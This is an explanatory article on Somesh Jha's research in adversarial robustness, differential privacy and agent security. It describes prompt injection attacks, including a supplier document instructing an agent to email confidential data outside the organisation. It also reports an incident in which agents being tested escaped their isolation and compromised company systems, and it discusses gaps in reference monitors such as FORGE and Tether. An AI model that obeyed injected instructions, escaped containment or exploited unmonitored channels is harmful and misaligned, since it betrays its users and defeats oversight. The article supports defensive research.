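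The problem disappears if k grows quickly enough, on the order of √(dn log n) for n training examples with d features each. The classifier then becomes about as robust as the Bayes optimal classifier, which always picks the most probable label. But such a large k isn't practical. One of the paper's experiments used 2,000 images of the digits 1 and 7, with 784 pixels each. Ignoring constant factors, the formula gives a k of about 3,450 for that dataset, which is more neighbours than there are images.

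Wang and colleagues therefore proposed keeping k = 1 and removing training examples until no two with different labels lie close together, while retaining those whose labels are clearly right. This beat the alternatives on an artificial two-dimensional dataset and on predicting the age of abalone from seven measurements. On the digits it did slightly worse against small changes and better against large ones. The proofs assume two classes, Euclidean distance, smoothly varying data and a very large training set. The method cannot make the classifier robust where the most probable label changes within a short distance.

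A proof of robustness usually rules out every adversarial example within some distance. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) asked whether making these examples too hard to find could be enough. Most encryption works this way, since an attacker with unlimited time could break it by trying every key.

They constructed a task where this works. Every input comes with a short digital signature, a code that anyone can check but that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The classifier checks the signature before it answers. An attacker who changes the input needs a new signature, and forging one would take an impractical amount of computation, though an attacker with unlimited computing power could do it and fool the classifier. Each input also contains the key for checking its signature, stored in an error-correcting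 code so that an attacker cannot substitute a different key by making a small change.

The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It measures a change by how many parts of the input differ. In this construction the classifier can also report tampering instead of giving a label, but in a second construction it always gives a label. Garg and colleagues also proved a converse, that any such gap between limited and unlimited attackers requires problems that are hard to solve on average. They left open whether the idea can help with image classification. Signatures alone would not protect a driverless car from stickers on a stop sign, because the camera would sign an authentic picture of the altered sign.

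### Models that decline to answer

A model that cannot classify every altered image correctly might at least have low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. In *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, Wu, Jang and colleagues (2017) assumed that natural images of each class lie on or near a separate manifold, a surface in the space of all possible images. A good model should be confident near these surfaces and unsure elsewhere. They proved that adversarial training encourages this behaviour. For example, if the average worst-case error is 0.5, at most 11 per cent of images can have an altered version nearby that the model gets wrong with 99 per cent confidence. For wrong answers at 50 per cent confidence, the bound is a weak 72 per cent. In experiments on CIFAR-10, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones when the changes were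 small, but not when they approached the usual limit of 8 levels.

Later studies of rejection usually counted any rejection of an altered image as a success, however slight the alteration. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can score well by this standard even if it rejects images that have barely changed. One published method scored 75.50 per cent on MNIST by that standard against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, but changes no larger than 0.02 could make it reject 99.30 per cent of the test images. If a car used such a model, an attacker could repeatedly make it stop recognising signs and call for a human driver.

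In stratified rejection, the cost of rejecting an image depends on how much the attacker changed it. Let B be the largest change the attacker can make. For each test image X, the attacker picks the altered image X′ within distance B that costs the model most:

- a wrong answer costs 1
- a rejection costs ℓ(r), where r is the distance from X to X′
- a correct answer costs 0

The total robust loss is the average over all test images. The function ℓ takes values from 0 to 1 and never increases with r, so the loss for rejecting a barely altered image is at least as large as the loss for rejecting a heavily altered one. A step function sets the loss to 1 up to some fraction of B and to 0 beyond it. A ramp sets the loss to (1 − r/B)ᵗ, so with t = 2 a rejection at half the maximum change has a loss of 0.25.

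Their defence takes an adversarially trained network and rejects an input if a search finds a different answer within a small distance of it. Suppose that every image is at least three quarters of B from the nearest point where the network's answer changes, and that the defence rejects anything within a quarter of B of such a point. A change of up to half of B can't reach the rejection zone, so the network still answers correctly. A larger change, up to B, can enter the zone or even cross to the wrong side, but it can't get out of the zone again, so the model rejects the image instead of getting it wrong.

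Chen and colleagues tested every method against a set of adaptive attacks. The table gives the total robust loss (lower is better) when rejecting a changed input is penalised only if the change is at most a tenth of B.

| Dataset | Best earlier method | New method | Best earlier method, larger changes | New method, larger changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.061 | 0.040 | 1.000 | 0.098 |
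| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.472 | 0.380 | 0.874 | 0.813 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.849 | 0.781 |

The larger changes exceeded any used in training, at 0.4 instead of 0.3 on MNIST and twice the usual limit on the other two datasets. The new method was outperformed only on MNIST, with a ramp that set a higher penalty for rejecting heavily altered images. Its improvement on MNIST is striking, but on CIFAR-10 an attacker still succeeded on 43 per cent of images with ordinary changes and 78 per cent with larger ones. The method also rejected about 5 per cent of the unaltered CIFAR-10 and SVHN images that it would otherwise have classified correctly.

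Very strong claims about rejection are also doubtful on theoretical grounds. Tramèr showed in 2022 that, given enough computing time, anyone with a model that reliably rejects adversarial examples could build one that correctly classifies those with changes half as large. A near-perfect detector would therefore imply a breakthrough in ordinary robustness. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) used Tramèr's construction for defence by combining rejection with transduction. In theory, the combination can tolerate changes three times as large as transduction alone can, though their algorithm may fail to find a suitable model. A practical version scored 73.9 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.6 per cent for the best ordinary model, but it got credit for rejecting altered images, which the ordinary model could not do.

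Ordinary models have since caught up with that figure. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached about 74 per cent without rejection, close to the best published results going into 2025. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures is nearly 100 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90 per cent as models and datasets grew, partly because some of the altered pictures no longer show what their labels say.

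Jha co-wrote many related papers, most of which appear in ML Anthology's *Jha, Somesh*:

- **Unusual inputs.** A 2021 framework looks for anomalies in the activity of a network's inner layers. ATOM, from the same year, trains a detector of unfamiliar inputs on the outliers it finds hardest.
- **Errors without labels.** Another 2021 method trains a group of models to disagree with the original on its likely mistakes, and uses the disagreements to estimate its accuracy on unlabelled data.
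- **Language models.** In *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2023), which is not in that list, Jha and Google researchers tuned language models to judge their own answers to questions, so that they could abstain when unsure.
- **Deepfakes.** D4 (2024) divides an image's frequencies among several detectors, so an attacker has to fool models that look at different parts of the signal.
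- **Manifolds.** A 2020 paper argues that defences which move an input back to the manifold can fail if their model of the manifold joins regions that are really separate.
- **Attributions.** An attribution scores how much each pixel contributed to an answer. A 2019 paper trains networks to keep these scores stable under small changes, and a 2020 paper finds that adversarial training concentrates them on fewer features.

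### Training with differential privacy

In the warfarin study, the formulas that kept patients' genes private gave worse doses. Wu, Li and colleagues, including Jha and Chaudhuri, tried to reduce this kind of loss of accuracy in *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics* (2017). Stochastic gradient descent trains a model by adjusting its weights using one or a few records at a time. Earlier private versions added noise at every step, so engineers had to rewrite the training software. The bolt-on method trains the model in the usual way and adds noise once, to the finished weights.

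The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity Δ, the furthest that the finished weights can move if one record changes. Suppose the program looks at one record at a time, with step size s, and that no record's gradient is longer than G. Each time it reaches the changed record, the two versions of the training run can move apart by at most 2Gs. If the error function is convex (bowl-shaped) and smooth and the steps are small enough, the other records never widen the gap. After k passes through the data,

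Δ = 2kGs

For a model with d weights, the method adds a random vector with an average length of dΔ/ε, where Δ is the sensitivity. Halving ε doubles the noise, and a model with ten times as many weights needs ten times as much noise for the same sensitivity. If the error function curves upwards strongly enough everywhere, the sensitivity is inversely proportional to the number of records, so models trained on larger datasets lose less accuracy.

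In tests, the method had up to four times the accuracy of earlier private algorithms and took almost no extra time. It was still less accurate than training without privacy when ε was small. The proof covers models such as logistic regression but not neural networks, whose error functions are not convex. Private training of neural networks usually limits the influence of each example and adds noise at every step.

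By 2025 differentially private training worked for language models, but with a considerable loss of capability. That September Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained privately from the start, which it judged about as capable as non-private models from five years earlier. The model's privacy guarantee, with ε of at most 2 and a very small allowance for failure, applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. At ε = 2, the theoretical limit on an attacker's membership advantage is still about 0.76, but Google's tests found no sign that the model had memorised its training text. The guarantee also doesn't hide a fact about someone that appears in many sequences.

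## What does Jha think it takes to secure language models and AI agents?

Jha and his co-authors argue that nobody can make a language model reliable enough for security to depend on it, so the software around the model has to block forbidden actions. They make the case most fully in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, published in May 2026 and since revised. Part of the idea goes back to a 2018 paper on driverless cars.

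### From driverless cars to generative AI

Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) objected in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* that most research on adversarial examples ignored the system around the neural network. If a car's network mistakes a parked van in an altered picture for a parked lorry, the car still steers around it, but the car may crash if the network misses the van altogether. A search for adversarial examples that counts both mistakes equally wastes effort on the harmless one.

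This also got around the lack of a logical specification for recognising a stop sign, because engineers can specify what a car must do. Dreossi and colleagues describe a suitable language, signal temporal logic, which states how measured quantities may change over time. For example, the rule that a car must stay more than two metres from every obstacle for the next minute could be

G[0, 60] (distance > 2)

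where G means "at every moment in the interval". The logic can also measure how narrowly the car kept to the rule, so a tester could look for near misses as well as crashes.

Dreossi and colleagues called their proposal semantic adversarial learning. The tester changes meaningful features of a scene, such as the position of another car, and looks for changes that make the whole system break its rule. The developers then train the network on those scenes, and also have it output more than a label. The supporting experiments were preliminary.

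By 2023 Jha was also working on what attackers could do with AI. On 27 June that year, experts met at Google for a one-day workshop on how attackers could use generative AI and how security measures should change in response. *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (2023) summarises their findings and sets research goals. It lists Jha as one of three contacts. The paper treats generative AI as a "dual-use" technology, meaning that it can be used for both productive and harmful purposes.

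Jha was blunter in a January 2024 lecture to Notre Dame students, which the university's student newspaper, The Observer, covered in *Wisconsin professor cautions against adversarial machine learning, generative AI*. He said language models had "basically given the advantage to attackers rather than the defenders" and had worsened deepfakes, fake news and spear-phishing (fraudulent messages tailored to one person). He thought the law lagged behind the technology, partly because policymakers lacked technical expertise. The only remedies he could suggest were education and involving more technical people.

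He also told the students that developers need a "security mindset" because "it's not enough to just look at accuracy". His examples included crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot and an Amazon résumé-sorting tool that was biased against women. Neither involved an attacker, but Jha was concerned about harmful mistakes as well as deliberate manipulation.

### Treating the model as untrusted

Tricking a chatbot makes it produce bad text, but tricking an agent can make it take harmful actions, such as emailing a confidential file to a stranger. Attackers usually do this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page, document or other content that the agent reads.

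A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. It often includes a hardware feature called the no-execute bit, which marks areas of memory as data so that the processor never runs their contents as a program. In their December 2025 report, Christodorescu and colleagues asked whether anyone could build a defence on a no-execute bit that worked only some of the time. A component that refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests still allows 1 per cent, which an attacker can exploit.

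Developers who rely on training a model never to do something put that model at the centre of their trusted base. Christodorescu and colleagues compared hoping for a model that is always harmless to hoping for software that is always harmless. They thought it might be impossible to build provable defences on such a base.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as an untrusted component. The surrounding system handles it the way an operating system handles an unknown program, as something that might attempt any action. When the model tries to open a file or send a message, a reference monitor outside the model intercepts the request, checks it against a policy, and allows or rejects it. If the monitor rejects a forbidden request, no security violation has occurred, even if an attacker has manipulated the model. The monitor must intercept every such request, and text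 on a web page must never be able to expand the agent's permissions.

The policy should follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. Suppose a user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers manage their projects. Christodorescu and colleagues would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but deny it access to everything else in the user's account.

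Limiting access isn't always enough. An agent may have good reason to read a customer file and to send email, but it should never email the file to an outsider. Information flow control deals with this by labelling data according to its source and sensitivity, and using the labels to restrict where the data may go.

Jha and his co-authors cite the record of broken defences, such as defensive distillation, and also analyse eleven real attacks on products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code. All eleven involved a failure to control the flow of information. They judge that established security principles could have prevented the attacks, but they reached this view after the fact and did not test it by experiment.

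### Three unsolved problems

Applying these principles to agents is hard, and the position paper sets out three research problems that stand in the way.

A language model reads instructions and data as one stream of tokens, whereas a processor can keep them apart because they sit in separate areas of memory. Developers can mark some of the text as data and train the model not to obey it, but attackers have found ways around such training. A strict ban on following instructions found in data would also make agents less useful, because an agent that reads the manual for a new tool has to follow the instructions in it. Somebody would need to define which new instructions an agent may follow, and existing security policies have no equivalent for this. Even perfect separation would not be enough, because false data can lead an agent to the wrong action without containing any instruction.

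An agent's policy is also hard to write in advance, because the task arrives in ordinary language and may change halfway through. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list its permissions ahead of time. If the GitLab user next asks for a summary of issue 745, the system could wipe the agent's memory and write a new policy, which is safe but loses useful context. It could instead extend the old policy, but the agent's memory would still hold text from strangers.

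Ideally, software would translate the user's words N into a formal policy P, and the two would agree on whether to allow each action in every situation the agent could reach. Nobody can check this directly because N is ambiguous. For example, "don't share sensitive data" doesn't specify which data is sensitive. Jha and his co-authors therefore seek something weaker, with an explicit vocabulary of what such words mean for a given agent, restricted forms of N and P that make checking more reliable, and a limit on how far P can differ from N.

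The problem of tracking information through a model may be the most serious, given that all eleven attacks involved information flow. When a model reads several sources and writes an answer, nobody can reliably tell which sources the answer drew on. The safe assumption is that it drew on all of them:

label(output) = label(source 1) ∪ label(source 2) ∪ …

After a few steps everything carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. Researchers might address this by estimating how much information from each source reaches the output, or by removing or altering a source and measuring how the agent's actions change. They could also try to trace the information through the model's internal workings, if they had a trustworthy explanation of those workings.

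### An email that FORGE blocks

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference monitor called FORGE, which Jha helped to develop. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document that contains an instruction to email internal data to an outsider. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file and tries to send the email.

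FORGE records these events in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later one that it may have influenced. Before the email goes out, FORGE checks it against a rule written in Datalog, a language for querying databases:

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

The rule blocks an action if it sends something outside the organisation, depends on untrusted input and depends on sensitive data. Other rules pass the last two labels along the arrows, so anything that depends on a labelled event gets the same label. The email depends on both the supplier's document and the confidential file, so FORGE blocks it whether or not the model recognised the trick. An email that drew only on the supplier's document would go through.

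Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which some of the text the agent reads contains hostile instructions. The agent used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The table gives percentages, and every version in it also had a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
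|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 83.7 | 72.5 |
| A language model chooses which tools to allow | 3.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 |
| FORGE with a strict information-flow policy | 0.6 | 33.2 | 34.4 |
| FORGE with the team's own policy | 0.9 | 62.5 | 63.8 |

With the team's own policy, only 0.9 per cent of the attacks were counted as successful, but the agent completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks. Excluding attempts that FORGE had in fact blocked, the figure is 0.2 per cent. Those attacks involved the agent's final written answers, which FORGE did not check in this test.

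The strict policy scored low because FORGE treats each message from the model as dependent on everything the model has read so far, and the policy forbids any consequential action once that includes untrusted text. The team's policy instead checks whether the user asked for the action and where details such as the recipient's address came from. This nearly doubled the number of completed tasks. The tool filter in the second row let through more attacks but left the agent more useful. Some users might prefer it, although the language model isn't guaranteed to choose the right tools.

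Enforcement can make an agent more useful. On a test of airline customer service, where the company's rules were already written down, FORGE raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent. In the retail version, the gain was only about one percentage point. When FORGE blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent can try something else.

FORGE guarantees that an action will not run if the policy denies it, provided that the monitor intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and the recorded events and dependencies are accurate. FORGE would not block a network connection that an agent opened through a channel it doesn't monitor.

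The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the policy is right. Users can write the Datalog rules themselves or have a language model translate them from ordinary language. The model may drop a condition or invent one, and FORGE would then enforce the wrong rule. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule is based on a requirement, but these checks don't prove the translation correct. FORGE also needs its policy before the agent starts work, so it doesn't solve the problem of tasks that change along the way.

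*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), which Jha co-wrote with researchers at Google, describes a newer monitor for agents that type commands into a computer's terminal, where it can be hard to predict what a command will do. The monitor runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records what the command does, and makes the changes permanent only if the policy allows them. It also keeps labels from one command to the next, so it can let an agent upload a harmless report but block the same upload command after the agent copies a confidential file over the report. The policies are written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so the people who write them can prove, for example, that no sequence of commands recorded by Tether lets an agent use the network after it has read a secret.

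On two sets of programming tasks, Tether blocked every attack that Sistla and colleagues counted as in scope, but it also wrongly blocked 2.3 per cent of the harmless runs on one set and 5.0 per cent on the other. The perfect score depends partly on their decision to exclude attacks that break no rule about the flow of data, and runs that involved outside systems Tether cannot trace, such as databases. Tether can, however, refuse all contact with those systems.

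### Would better models be enough?

Jha and his co-authors answer two objections in the position paper. One is that developers should simply make models more robust. They accept that this prevents many attacks, and that outside controls take engineering effort and reduce speed and usefulness. But a model that decides for itself what the user has authorised must interpret ambiguous language, and an attacker can influence that interpretation by changing what the model reads. A second model that guards the first has the same weakness, and attackers have beaten both together. Jha and his co-authors want robust models as one layer of defence, with a separate monitor that still checks each action.

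Jha has also continued to work on the models themselves. ARMOR (2026) trains a language model to work out the real intent behind a disguised request before deciding whether to answer. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) presents a way to embed in a model's choice of words a hidden digital signature that anyone can check.

Two other papers he co-wrote test how far people can trust what a model seems to understand. *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* (2024) changes one logical feature of a program at a time and checks whether a model's predictions respond correctly. The ten models it tested often failed on basic ideas such as how data moves through a program, although models have improved greatly since then. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2025) sets out axioms that an explanation of a network's inner workings should satisfy. The explanation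 must match what each part of the network computes, both separately and when the parts are combined. Such tests would matter for information flow control, because relying on a plausible but wrong explanation would lead to wrong labels on data.

### Can outside controls contain a capable agent?

The other objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will find a way out of whatever confines it. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, agents that OpenAI was testing internally with some safeguards switched off got around their isolation and compromised systems at both companies. Jha and his co-authors reply that the isolation failed because it did not apply the principles completely. They add that people can read an explicit policy, analyse it and tighten it without accidentally permitting something new, and that they can do none of this with a model's training.

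The reply is reasonable but hard to test, because almost any escape can be described afterwards as a failure to mediate some action. A principle that works only when applied perfectly may not be very reassuring if that never happens in large systems. The authors themselves say that complete containment is difficult to build, especially when it relies on big, general-purpose services.

Other researchers also want to enforce security outside the model but doubt that fixed rules are enough. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, note that a rule can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service but not from sharing too much with an approved one. A patient's medical details may be appropriate to share with a health app but not with a restaurant booking service, even if the agent is allowed to use both. They propose a checkpoint beside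 each agent that applies fixed rules to clear cases and sends the rest to a component that considers context, possibly with the help of a language model.

That would bring back the unpredictability that Jha wants to keep out of the trusted base. The position paper argues that a language model is an unsatisfactory monitor because nobody can specify exactly what it will allow or prove that it will resist manipulation. The disagreement is narrower in practice, since FORGE also lets policy writers use a classifier where a rule needs one.

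*Securing Agentic AI* (2026) criticises monitors that judge each action in isolation, because a series of individually harmless steps can add up to a breach. This criticism applies more to simple lists of permitted actions than to FORGE and Tether, which both take earlier events into account. The paper also calls for guarantees about the combined behaviour of many interacting agents. FORGE can track influence from one agent to another, but only if it observes their messages.

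The position paper leaves deception, hallucination and broader questions of existential risk outside its scope. Its approach would still apply to a deceptive model, since the monitor blocks forbidden actions regardless of why the model attempts them. But it would not stop a model from misleading someone with an answer that the policy allows.
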